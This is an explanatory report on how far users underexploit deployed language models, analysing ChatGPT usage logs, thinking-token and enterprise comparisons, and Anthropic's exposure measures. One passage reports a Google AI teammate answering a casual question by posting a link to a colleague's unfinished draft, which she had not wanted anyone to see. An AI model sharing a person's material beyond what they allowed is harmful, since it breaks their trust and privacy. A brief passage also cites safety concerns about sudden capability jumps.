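# Evidence that users underexploit capabilities already present in deployed language models

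## What it means to underuse a language model

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to an instruction. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have made these models an everyday tool. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Some researchers, and OpenAI itself, believe that most of those people ask for much less than the models can do. This shortfall is usually called "capability overhang". It is an open question how much of it comes from users, from products and from the models' own weaknesses.

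In *The Overhang*, a September 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a copy of his forthcoming book and asking for a trailer, without specifying how to make it. The model built an animated scene in the 3D modelling program Blender, wrote a script with jokes, worked out how to generate voices, music and sound effects, and returned a film after 45 minutes. The post also describes Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rebuilding Umberto Eco's Milan library in 3D from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. The model placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots, marked each book as certain, a guess or unknown, and used fog to represent bookcases the cameras never reached. Mollick estimates that people would have needed weeks for this.

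Most requests are nothing like Mollick's projects. OpenAI runs an automatic classifier over a million messages a month from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reported that in September 2026 practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, made up 28.1% of them, writing 21.4% and looking things up 20.2%. Rijo (2026) went through all the published files for *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and found that help with programming, maths and data came to 4.6%. Only about a third of the messages concerned work. The sample leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. The classifier also sorts messages by topic rather than difficulty, and a question about a sick parent can be harder than a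 request for code. The figures therefore do not measure how far most people fall short of what they could get from the model.

### Prompts, tokens, reasoning models and agents

A prompt is whatever the user gives the model to respond to, such as a question, an instruction, or a document with a request attached. Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and providers measure usage by counting them.

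A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This takes longer and gives better answers to hard questions. The tokens in those steps are called thinking tokens, and OpenAI treats their number as a rough gauge of how much a user has asked for.

An agent is a model with tools, such as files, a browser or a command line, that let it carry out a task in many steps. GPT-6 Astra worked as an agent when it made the trailer. When Mollick asked for a more cinematic second version, the model used its own Blender animation as a storyboard, operated a video generator through his browser and edited the resulting shots together.

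### Scores, skilled use, typical use and value

The phrase "what AI can do" may refer to a model's score on a test. For example, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, performs at the level of industry experts on about 70% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. The phrase may also refer to what a model does when a competent person sets it up and instructs it well. For a model already on sale or free to use, this is its deployed capability. What a typical user asks of the model is a third quantity, and the value that user receives, in time saved, money earned or better decisions, is a fourth.

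Underuse is the gap between what a skilled user gets from a language model and what a typical user asks of it. A test score would be a poor measure of the upper end of that gap, because test tasks are already well specified, and a good part of real work is specifying the task.

The gap between what a model can do and the value people get from it is a poor measure of underuse, though OpenAI has used it. OpenAI's January 2026 report compares what AI tools can do with how typical users use them, but *AI for self empowerment* (2026), an OpenAI post from the same month, compares what AI systems can do with the value that people, businesses and countries capture. People can get a lot of value from a model while using little of its ability. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch family doctor with two clinics and about 4,300 patients, built custom versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients, and she estimates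 that this saves her a third of her time. OpenAI chose her story for its report, so her case is not typical, but the value to her is large even though drafting replies is an easy task for a current model.

A team may use a model fully while its employer gains little. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that executives at firms that adopted AI aggressively keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the wider firm has seen infighting and confusion instead of a general boom. The multiples are executives' impressions, reported secondhand, but the pattern is plausible.

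A skilled user's results are an imperfect benchmark for measuring underuse. Mollick did not know that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender until it did so, which suggests that even an expert's results are only a lower bound on what a model can do. On the other hand, he chose which projects to show, admits that they contain plenty of flaws, and had a book on the subject coming out the next month. His examples show that a model can do such things, but they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed for someone else.

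Mollick judged in September that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks' worth of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". In January, OpenAI had described the best models as reliable on tasks that take a human expert more than 30 minutes, up from about one minute in 2022. The first is a practitioner's judgement of guided projects and the second is a measurement on set tasks, so the difference between them doesn't show eight months of progress. Progress has still been fast. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. But the models remain weak at some things most office workers do well. Google researchers put an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. It got a lot of work done, but it also answered a casual question about a poster by posting a link to the unfinished draft, which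 the poster's owner had not wanted anyone to see.

### Two meanings of "capability overhang"

In its older sense, the phrase refers to abilities that a model has but nobody has yet drawn out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used it this way in *Import AI 310* (Clark, 2022) in November 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out. He was discussing a list by the researcher Jason Wei of 137 abilities that appear abruptly as language models grow, from arithmetic to Swahili proverbs. Clark argued that people had found these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, and he asked about all the abilities nobody had thought to test for. The following March he made the same point about GPT-4 in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2023), writing that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what they had released, so nobody knew the full extent of the possible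 misuse either.

The clearest case is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. This often improves the answers, sometimes by a lot. Andy Matuschak's note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* points out that the paper on the technique came 19 months after the paper that introduced GPT-3. For a year and a half, then, a publicly available model had been much more capable than people thought. *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, an essay on the growth of language models, states the general principle that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model may have an ability and still answer badly because the prompt was bad.

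Safety researchers care about this kind of overhang because it could make progress sudden. *Agency overhang as a proxy for sharp left turn* describes the mechanism. A system improves steadily at many skills, but the lack of one particular skill holds it back in most domains. Then some input supplies what was missing, and the abilities it already had become much more effective at once. (Forecasters also speak of a "hardware overhang", which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a stock of computers large enough to run many powerful AI systems as soon as someone writes the software. That is a separate matter.)

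Estimates of how much undiscovered ability remains in current models are guesswork. One contributor to the forum discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* thinks the amount has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, now brings out much of the ability that users once needed clever prompts to get. The contributor acknowledges that messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check, may be an exception.

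In the newer sense, an overhang is the set of abilities that some users draw out of a model and most do not. OpenAI meant this in January 2026 when it described a gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and when it reported that heavy users of its Plus plan use seven times as many thinking tokens as typical ones. Mollick's *The Overhang* defines it similarly, as the gap between what the models can do and "what almost anyone is doing with them". His book, as quoted in Business Today's *ChatGPT made homework easier, but grades fell 17%*, traces the overhang to AI being "much more capable than most people think". This description assumes that people underuse AI because they don't know what it can do, which is only one possible cause.

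Chain-of-thought prompting has been an overhang in both senses. At first, almost nobody knew that models had this ability. After researchers published the technique, people who had read about it could get better answers than people who had not, from the same model at the same price. Developers then built reasoning models, which work through the steps without being asked, and the gap closed for everyone whose chatbot used such a model by default. An overhang in the newer sense can therefore disappear without users learning anything.

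The newer sense is the relevant one for underuse. It is also easier to study, because researchers with the data can compare what different people do with the same model, but they cannot count abilities that nobody has found.

### What could cause the gap

OpenAI sorts the causes of underuse into access and agency, where agency means the ability and incentive to use AI. This scheme mostly leaves out faults in the product, perhaps because OpenAI sells it. A fuller list has five causes, and more than one may apply to the same person.

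The user may not know what is possible. Mollick, who writes about these tools for a living, learned about Blender by watching it happen, and most people experiment far less than he does. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task, out of 53, as in their first 28 days. This fits only loosely, because a count of tasks ever tried can't go down, and someone who signs up in November and first asks about a tax form in April may have known all along that ChatGPT could help with it.

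A user may also know that a task is possible but not how to ask for it. Models have learned a great deal of design theory, statistics and management method, but in Mollick's experience they seldom use it unprompted. When they build a web page, they tend to put a small headline above each headline. A user who knows some design recognizes these as "eyebrows" and tells the model to stop adding them. Other users notice that the page looks slightly off but can't name the problem.

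Access and defaults may matter more than either kind of knowledge. A default is the model and settings that a user gets without choosing anything. In December 2023, when GPT-4 cost money and a weaker model was free, Mollick noted that almost no one raised a hand when he asked a group whether they used GPT-4. In a remark that Willison also quoted, he suspected that most people were unimpressed by the technology because OpenAI gave away the "bad" AI. Those people were fairly judging the product they had.

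Users may also leave a model's capabilities unused because its output takes effort to check. The economist Christian Catalini, whom *Fragments* (2026) quotes, argues that AI has made it much easier to generate things but no easier to verify them. He says chat, images and code were the first successful products because a user can judge the tone of a message, look at a picture or run a test on a program. A legal analysis is harder to check. If writing a memo takes two hours and checking the model's version takes ninety minutes, the model saves half an hour when it is right and wastes ninety minutes when the memo is useless. Mollick could spot the errors in his projects because he knew Zork (a 1977 text game that he had GPT-6 Astra turn into a 3D one), Eco and his own book. Checking takes more effort in areas people know less well, and they may sensibly decide not to use the model there.

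Finally, users may not need the capabilities they leave unused. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and gets a good one has what they wanted. The gap between skilled and typical users remains in such cases, but closing it would not help anyone.

How fast better models would spread depends on which of these causes dominates. If people do not know what to ask for, they would probably use a more capable model the same way, and its new abilities might go unused for years. If people use models less because they have to check the output, a more reliable model removes that obstacle, and use could climb quickly. Defaults can change faster still, since a company can switch every user to a better model overnight. People with no need for today's abilities will take up a better model only if it does something they want. We therefore can't predict from the size of the gap alone whether uptake will be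 slow or sudden.

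## What providers' logs show about depth of use

The companies that run chatbots can directly measure part of the gap between what their models can do and what people use them for, because every request passes through their computers. OpenAI has published far more of this evidence than its rivals. Its researchers can compare people who pay the same price for the same models and measure how much work the models did in reply, but they can't see what users might have asked for and didn't.

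### What people ask ChatGPT for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen consumer conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. They excluded company and school accounts, users under 18, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and logged-out use.

No researcher read the messages. A program removed personal details, and then a small language model, GPT-5 mini, put each message into one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. They also gave the model the ten preceding messages, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear unless you know that the user had just asked for things to do with teenagers. To check the labels, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed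 to share them, and found that the model's labels correlated highly with people's.

By July 2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, writing 24% and looking things up 24%. Over the whole period, computer programming made up 4.2%, calculations 3% and data analysis 0.4%. Even the writing requests were mostly modest, as about two-thirds asked the model to edit, translate or summarize text the user supplied.

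The researchers also sorted messages by purpose. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "doing" (having the model produce something, such as an email or code) and 11% were "expressing" (neither). By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%.

The split between asking and doing messages gives little idea of how much of a model's ability a person draws on, because asking is often the more demanding use. For example, a question about whether the argument in a grant proposal holds up counts as asking, while a request to fix the commas in an email counts as doing. When people in computer-related jobs used ChatGPT for work, 47% of their messages were asking, against 32% for people in non-professional jobs.

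The mix of topics has hardly changed since. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, the shares of guidance, writing and looking things up were all within four percentage points of these, and technical help was still around 5%. According to OpenAI, multimedia, mostly making and analysing images, had reached 7.8% by the summer, from just over 7% a year before. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has changed its sampling. It began its regular releases with 100,000 messages a month, and it adds random noise to every published share so that nobody can trace a single message.

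Models improved a great deal over those fourteen months, so the steadiness could mean that most people kept their old habits. It could also mean that deeper work moved to other products. For example, these figures leave out a programmer's coding work once she switches from pasting code into ChatGPT to giving whole tasks to Codex.

Some users may reasonably send fewer requests of a certain kind because they have learned that the model often handles them badly. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to check each user's next message for signs of satisfaction or annoyance. It rated 2.7 exchanges good for every bad one in technical help, and more than seven in self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection. Multimedia doesn't fit this explanation, because it had the worst ratio, 1.7, yet its share of usage more than tripled in a year.

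### Counting thinking tokens

In January 2026 OpenAI tried to measure depth of use directly by counting thinking tokens, on the theory that harder questions make a model produce more of them. The analysts looked only at subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, because they all had automatic access to reasoning models and tools. Power users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many thinking tokens in total as the typical user, at the median, and almost three times as many per message.

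A user's total thinking tokens equal the number of messages multiplied by the thinking tokens per message. The power user's total is seven times as high, so they seem to send about 2.3 times as many messages and use three times as many thinking tokens on each (7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3). On this reading, depth accounts for somewhat more of the difference than volume.

However, ratios of percentiles do not multiply exactly. The person who sends the most messages is usually not the person who sends the hardest ones, and OpenAI does not explain whether the threefold figure describes the users with the highest totals or comes from a separate ranking by tokens per message. If it comes from a separate ranking, the message gap could be a good deal larger than 2.3. Suppose that messages and tokens per message both follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a long tail of heavy users)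 and that they are unrelated. The squared logarithms of the ratios then add up:

(ln 7)² = (ln 3)² + (ln *m*)²

Here *m*, the ratio for messages, is about 5. If instead the people who send the most messages are exactly those who send the hardest ones, *m* is 2.3. The true value is probably between the two, and over most of that range volume contributes at least as much as depth. The published numbers show only that power users send more messages and use the models in more depth.

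OpenAI also compared Plus subscribers with its own staff. The average employee consumed 15 times as many thinking tokens as the typical (median) Plus user, and more than five times as many per message, which would mean about three times as many messages. Comparing an average with a median overstates the gap, because a few very heavy users pull the average up. On the same lognormal assumption, the average Plus user consumes about twice as much as the typical one, so the average employee would consume only seven or eight times as much as the average subscriber. That gap is still large, especially since the count left out Codex, where OpenAI's engineers do much of their work. But an AI company's staff are an unusual benchmark for other users, because they know the product very well and many of them write code or do research all day.

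Almost any activity has a 95th percentile far above its median. A few people borrow most of the library books, for example, but a sevenfold gap in borrowing would not show that the typical person underuses the library. A gap in usage is evidence of underuse only if the people compared had similar needs, and OpenAI did not measure needs. It conceded that its measure is "an imperfect proxy" because it doesn't capture the full extent of what the tools can do.

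Who subscribes also affects the result. Among Plus users, those in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the most thinking tokens on average, ahead of users in much richer countries. OpenAI suggests this is because $20 is a larger share of income there, so only keen users subscribe. In rich countries, by the same reasoning, some people probably subscribe and then barely use ChatGPT, which lowers the median and widens the gap. But the analysis left out free users, who are the large majority, and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. OpenAI thinks its estimate is too low for this sort of reason. It is probably right that the gap is wider across all users, though much of the additional difference would reflect which plan people pay for.

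### Features never used and tasks newly tried

*The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports how many users of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, had never used some of its features. Among people who used ChatGPT at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, although their employers were already paying for all three.

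Among daily users, the shares who had never tried these tools were 3%, 1% and 1%. OpenAI's January report on the overhang cited the monthly figures but not the daily ones. Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT every day has tried these tools, so the people who haven't are mostly light users. Some may be light users because nobody has shown them what ChatGPT can do with a spreadsheet, while others may not work with spreadsheets at all. Reasoning is a special case because many people first used it without choosing to, when GPT-5 began selecting it automatically in August 2025.

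Having used a tool once also shows little about depth of use, so OpenAI's comparison of people in the same line of work is more informative. Among employees whose job is data analysis, those at the 95th percentile used the data-analysis tool 16 times as much as the median. All of them have data to analyse and access to the tool. Some of the difference must come from differences between jobs with the same title, or from analysts who prefer other software, but underuse could still account for much of it.

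In the same source, employees at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages overall as the median employee. When OpenAI ranked employees separately for each type of task, the gap was larger in every case: 17 times for coding, 11 for writing, 10 for analysis, 9 for information gathering, 9 for how-to guidance and 8 for creative media. If the same people led in every task, the overall gap would have to be between 8 and 17. The most likely explanation is that different people lead in different tasks, so those who use ChatGPT heavily for coding often use it an ordinary amount for writing. Many employees who seem to underuse ChatGPT for one task may therefore be heavy users for another, though OpenAI doesn't give enough detail to rule out a difference in which employees it counted.

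OpenAI matched its logs to a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies and found that people who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task reported saving five times as much time as people who used it for about four. It concluded that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use", but this comparison measured breadth, and people may use ChatGPT for more kinds of task because their jobs give them more time to save. An analyst who spends the week on memos, spreadsheets and code has more occasions to use ChatGPT, and more time to save, than a site manager who spends the day on his feet. Getting the site manager to try three more kinds of task would not give him the analyst's opportunities to save time.

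In a 0.1% sample of new accounts, OpenAI found that the number of tasks users had tried doubled within six months. This evidence has a similar weakness, because occasional tasks could account for the whole increase. Someone might have four tasks that come up every month and twelve that each come up about twice a year, such as writing a birthday speech. On average, she would try about six of them in the first month and would have tried about twelve after six months, so her count would double even if she learned nothing about ChatGPT.

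After six months, users were also sending 50% more messages a day. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues saw the same pattern in earlier data, where messages per active user rose within every group of people who had signed up at the same time. They attribute the rise to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for abilities the models already had. The second cause is what we would expect if users had been underusing the models. But the models were improving during this time, so we can't tell from the logs how much each cause contributed.

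### The gap between firms

OpenAI has published three comparisons between its heaviest corporate customers, which it calls frontier firms, and typical ones. The headline number grew each time, but the definition also changed. The comparisons in the table come, in order, from *The state of enterprise AI*, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* and *Enterprise signals*.

| Published | Firms compared | What OpenAI counted | Gap |
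|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 95th percentile and median | Messages per seat (paid licence) | About 2 times |
| May 2026 | 95th percentile and median | Tokens generated per worker | 3.5 times (2 times in April 2025) |
| August 2026 | Top tenth and middle tenth, ranked afresh each month | Output tokens per active user | 8.3 times in June (2.6 times in January) |

In the May edition, OpenAI stressed that message volume explained only 36% of the gap and that most of the rest came from deeper use. The full version, OpenAI's *B2B Signals* (2026), explains that typical firms would close 36% of the gap if they sent messages as often as frontier firms. The gap is 2.5 (3.5 minus 1), and 36% of it is 0.9. This implies that frontier firms send about 1.9 times as many messages per worker, which fits the December figure, and that each message produces about 1.8 times as many tokens.

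Those two factors are nearly the same size. Message volume accounts for only 36% of the gap because OpenAI changed the number of messages first and attributed the rest to depth. If it had started with depth, giving typical firms 1.8 times as many tokens per message, depth would have accounted for about 34% of the gap and message volume for the other 66%. Roughly 30% of the gap exists only because frontier firms both send more messages and get more tokens from each one, so it belongs to neither factor alone. OpenAI's statement that frontier firms lead mainly through depth therefore results from the order of its calculation.

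The differences between tools are better evidence of underuse. Frontier firms sent 16 times as many Codex messages per worker as typical firms, 7 times as many messages about education and learning, and 4 times as many about coding. The gap was smallest for how-to guidance and writing, and fairly small for search, data analysis and uploading files. Typical firms seem to have adopted the tools that resemble software they already had, and to lag most with those that require delegating a task.

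In August OpenAI began comparing the middle with the average of the top tenth of firms instead of the firm at the 95th percentile. The top tenth includes the most extreme customers, so the new gap will usually be wider for the same set of firms. If use per head is roughly lognormal, a gap of 8.3 under the new definition corresponds to about 6.4 at the 95th percentile. The change of definition would then account for some of the jump from 3.5 to 8.3, but not most of it. The switch from workers to active users could raise or lower the gap.

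Ranking firms each month by their AI use and then comparing the top group's use with the middle group's guarantees a gap. If a thousand firms all used AI to the same extent, but chance varied each firm's monthly total like a roll of two dice, the top tenth would average about 11 and the middle tenth 7. That is a gap of nearly 60% every month, even though the top tenth would contain different firms each time.

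Constant random variation among firms would produce a constant gap, so if the gap triples in five months under one definition, the firms have spread out. This doesn't show that particular firms are "pulling away", as OpenAI puts it, because the top tenth in June may not be the same firms as in January. A bank that used Codex to rewrite an old payments system in June might have been a typical firm in April and might be one again by September. To show that leaders were pulling away, OpenAI would have to track the firms that led in January.

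The spread probably has a lot to do with agents, which write far more text per job than a chatbot does. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that chat and similar tools still generated the overwhelming majority of enterprise tokens up to March 2026. By June, Codex alone generated 64%. A firm where thirty engineers run agents all day can reach the top tenth while its sales and legal staff use ChatGPT much as everyone else does. The gap is wider in information and technology (11.7 times) than in manufacturing (5.3 times), which fits this explanation. Typical firms' token use had also grown 1.9 to 2.8 times in a year, depending on the industry.

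OpenAI did not rank firms by plugin use, so its figures on plugins avoid the ranking problem. Each week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used plugins, which bundle instructions with connections to a company's own data and tools, against 9% at typical firms. For "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions, the shares were 19% and 3%. This is reasonable evidence that firms with many tokens per user also set the models up better. But about four in five active users at frontier firms did not use a plugin in a given week, like most active users at typical firms.

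Dividing by active users also distorts the ranking of firms. If a firm has 100 enthusiasts who each generate 100,000 tokens a week, and it gives ChatGPT to 900 more employees who each generate 10,000, total use nearly doubles but tokens per active user drop from 100,000 to 19,000. The firm falls in the ranking even though ten times as many of its employees now use ChatGPT.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues warn that no single measure captures how intensively a firm uses AI. Among American public companies, for example, larger firms were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. A second analysis, of 1,764 organizations six months after they adopted it, found that early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) puts the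 difference between early-career employees and executives at 13 messages a week, and suggests that leaders find the employees with the strongest AI habits and share their methods. These figures don't establish that executives underuse ChatGPT, because a message count gives the same weight to a question about a merger as to a request to shorten an email, and the researchers could not count the employees in each group who never logged in.

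Firms look less behind in breadth of use, because their employees were using ChatGPT for a wide range of tasks, though most of these uses were occasional. In a typical week, more than half of active users in the 973 organizations with task data used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical work on computers. Market research, legal work and tax questions each had many users too, but accounted for few messages.

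### What a token is worth

OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one. Skill can also lower the count. A user who gives an agent clear instructions and the right files may get a finished report in one run, while a colleague who explains the job badly sends it back four times and generates several times as many tokens. By this measure, use also looks deep when an agent keeps failing a test and retrying, or when a user picks the slowest reasoning setting for every question. A new model that reaches the same answer in half as many steps would make everyone's use look shallower.

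The number of tokens a firm generates may not closely track the value it gets from AI. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that the public companies with the heaviest use had higher revenue and market value per employee, but revenue per employee had no meaningful relationship with output tokens per employee once they controlled for size and other characteristics. The financial figures also predate the AI usage, so even a strong relationship would have shown only that productive firms use more AI, not that AI made them productive.

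More seriously, the logs lack context about what users are trying to achieve. A lawyer who pastes in a contract and asks for a summary may need only that, or she may need to know how the contract differs from the firm's last forty and not realize that the model could tell her. The log entry is identical in both cases, and a classifier will label it as writing. Measuring underuse properly would require sampling real requests, learning what each person was trying to achieve, and having a skilled user attempt the same thing with the same model. Automated labels, which OpenAI uses to protect privacy, can't replace that. OpenAI's logs also omit what people do with other companies' models, so a firm whose programmers all use Claude will appear to use AI less deeply than it does.

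### OpenAI's interest in the conclusion

OpenAI sells the products it says people should use more. The January report that defined the overhang also offered governments training, school programmes and startup schemes through OpenAI for Countries. *B2B Signals* advises companies to move from chatting with AI to delegating work to agents, which use many more tokens. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to benchmark them against frontier firms.

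OpenAI's interest in these findings is no reason to doubt the raw counts. The company has few obvious motives to falsify them, and several of its choices made the gap look smaller, such as leaving Codex out of the comparison with its own staff. Its interest is more visible in how it presented the counts, such as comparing an average employee with a median customer or reporting monthly users without daily ones. It is most visible in OpenAI's December 2025 claim that the main constraints on organizations were "no longer model performance or tooling" but readiness and implementation. Its logs can't support that claim, because firms that aren't ready for agents and firms that tried agents and found them unreliable both generate few tokens.

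OpenAI gave a more careful account in August. It said agents had spread more slowly outside software because much office work gives a model little context, is hard to specify and has no clear test of success. Better staff training would remove only some of these limits on what the models can do for people. Microsoft, like OpenAI, sells the assistant it studied. Its study, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), found people using M365 Copilot Chat for everyday work across many occupations, with "sizable areas" left for adoption to grow.

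Anyone can download the monthly shares for consumer ChatGPT and recalculate the trends. But OpenAI has not released the user-level data behind the sevenfold gap or the firm-level data behind the 8.3 figure, so nobody outside the company can test whether the same firms stay at the top from month to month.

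## Tasks a model could speed up compared with tasks it is used for

Usage logs don't record what people could have asked a model to do but didn't. To estimate this, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a paper by two Anthropic researchers, starts from a list of the tasks people do at work. It compares the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle speed up (theoretical exposure) with the share for which the researchers could see people using Claude at work (observed exposure). For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. The method itself creates a good part of this gap, so the gap is not a direct measure of unused capability.

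### From a list of tasks to a percentage

The tasks come from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that divides about 800 occupations into tasks such as "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies".

The ratings of what is possible come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study led by researchers at OpenAI. People and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task scored 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. For a score of 1, the judges had to assume the model could take in only 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events.

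Anthropic then matches Claude conversations to the same tasks. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), a program represents the meaning of each conversation and task description as a list of numbers and assigns the conversation to the task with the closest numbers. Massenkoff and McCrory used data from August and November 2025, including requests that companies' own software sends to Claude.

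A task gets no credit if its 2023 rating is 0, or if it has fewer than 100 work-related uses in the data. Otherwise it gets between 0.5 and 1. It gets 0.5 if people work through it together with Claude, 1 if they hand it over completely, and something in between if they do both. Observed exposure adds up the credits, weighted by time:

observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × credit)

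Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) note in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that Claude itself estimated the time shares and that 100 uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic. The data must therefore contain around four million conversations and requests.

Office and administrative occupations had a theoretical exposure of 90%. Massenkoff and McCrory gave observed exposure for most groups only in a chart, but Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) listed 34.3% for office work, 28.4% for business and finance, 26.9% for sales, 20.4% for legal work and 18.2% for education. It also listed 35.8% for computer and mathematical work, where Anthropic's text has 33%. Among individual occupations, computer programmers had the highest observed exposure at 75%, followed by customer service representatives at 70% and data entry keyers at 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle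 mechanics, were in occupations with no observed exposure.

### A worked example

Consider the office manager of a small theatre, whose job consists of five tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Share of time | 2023 rating | 100 work uses of Claude? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters and emails | 30% | 1 | Yes | 0.6 |
| Updating the booking system | 25% | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| Reviewing suppliers' contracts | 20% | 1 | Yes | 0.5 |
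| Dealing with visitors in person | 15% | 0 | No | 0 |
| Preparing the monthly accounts | 10% | 0.5 | Yes | 0.8 |

A model could speed up every task in the job except dealing with visitors, so the job's theoretical exposure is 85%. Its observed exposure is 36%, or 49 percentage points lower, with 18% from the letters, 10% from the contracts and 8% from the accounts.

Only 25 of those points come from a task that people don't use Claude for, the booking system. The other 24 come from tasks they do use it for but don't hand over completely. A manager who goes through a contract with Claude clause by clause to understand what she is signing gets half credit. Giving half credit makes sense for Massenkoff and McCrory's purpose of spotting jobs at risk, because a task that people hand over completely is more likely to disappear from someone's job. It makes much less sense for measuring underuse,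 since working through a contract with the model may be the best way to use it.

Since every credit is at least 0.5, the share of working time in tasks with any counted use can be at most twice the observed exposure. This gives a range for the part of the gap that comes from unused tasks. (The theoretical figure for legal work is a reading of Anthropic's chart.)

| Occupations | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure | Time in tasks with any counted use | Gap from unused tasks |
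|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 33% | 33–66% | 28–61 points |
| Office and administrative | 90% | 34% | 34–69% | 21–56 points |
| Legal | About 90% | 20% | 20–41% | 49–70 points |

The credits also depend on the product. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that people worked with Claude, instead of handing the task over, in 56% of conversations on its website in January 2025. That share fell below the share of handovers in August and was back at 52% in November. They suggest that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more. Anthropic's June 2026 report in the same series found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products, but one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. If writers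 moved from chat to Claude Code, observed exposure would rise even if they asked for the same articles.

### Ratings from 2023

Massenkoff and McCrory chart theoretical exposure in blue and observed exposure in red, and predict that "the red area will grow to cover the blue". Romero (2026) argues in *Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot* that the gap could just as well reflect the limits of the models, and that the blue area is inflated.

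The ratings partly support Romero. With tool-dependent tasks at half weight, Mouchel and colleagues calculate an average 2023 rating of 0.49 for legal occupations, while Anthropic's chart puts their theoretical exposure near 90%. Both numbers could be right if about 8% of legal work scored 1 and 82% scored 0.5. Most of the gap probably arises because the chart counts tool-dependent tasks in full, though differences in how the two teams weight tasks may explain some of it. Across all occupations, 41.4% of tasks had the tool-dependent rating in 2023 and only 13.5% scored 1. Most of the blue area therefore represents work that a model could speed up if somebody built the software, and workers who don't have that software aren't underusing the model on those tasks.

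Some of the software now exists, so Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate all the tasks again in 2026. They told the models to assume a chatbot that can browse the web and work in office programs. Six of the seven gave more tasks a score of 1 than GPT-4 had in 2023, but they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the tool-dependent class. Together with the average score, this implies that they rated roughly 40% of tasks as exposed to some degree, down from 55%. In the version of the index that the team also fitted to Claude usage, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

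The right size for the blue area is still uncertain, because the models' judgements depended heavily on the prompt. The 40% comes from prompts that included news and research on AI, details of the workplace and an instruction to find the step that takes up most of the task's time. Without this material, the same models gave an average score of 0.465, well above GPT-4's 0.348. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes another replication, in which three newer models applied the original 2023 criteria and their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6.

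The weight given to tool-dependent tasks matters even more. Using the 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues counted 5.5 million American workers in occupations with an exposure above 0.5 if tool-dependent tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count for half and 74.1 million if they count in full. They point out that no data can determine the right weight, because it depends on how much credit to give software nobody has built yet.

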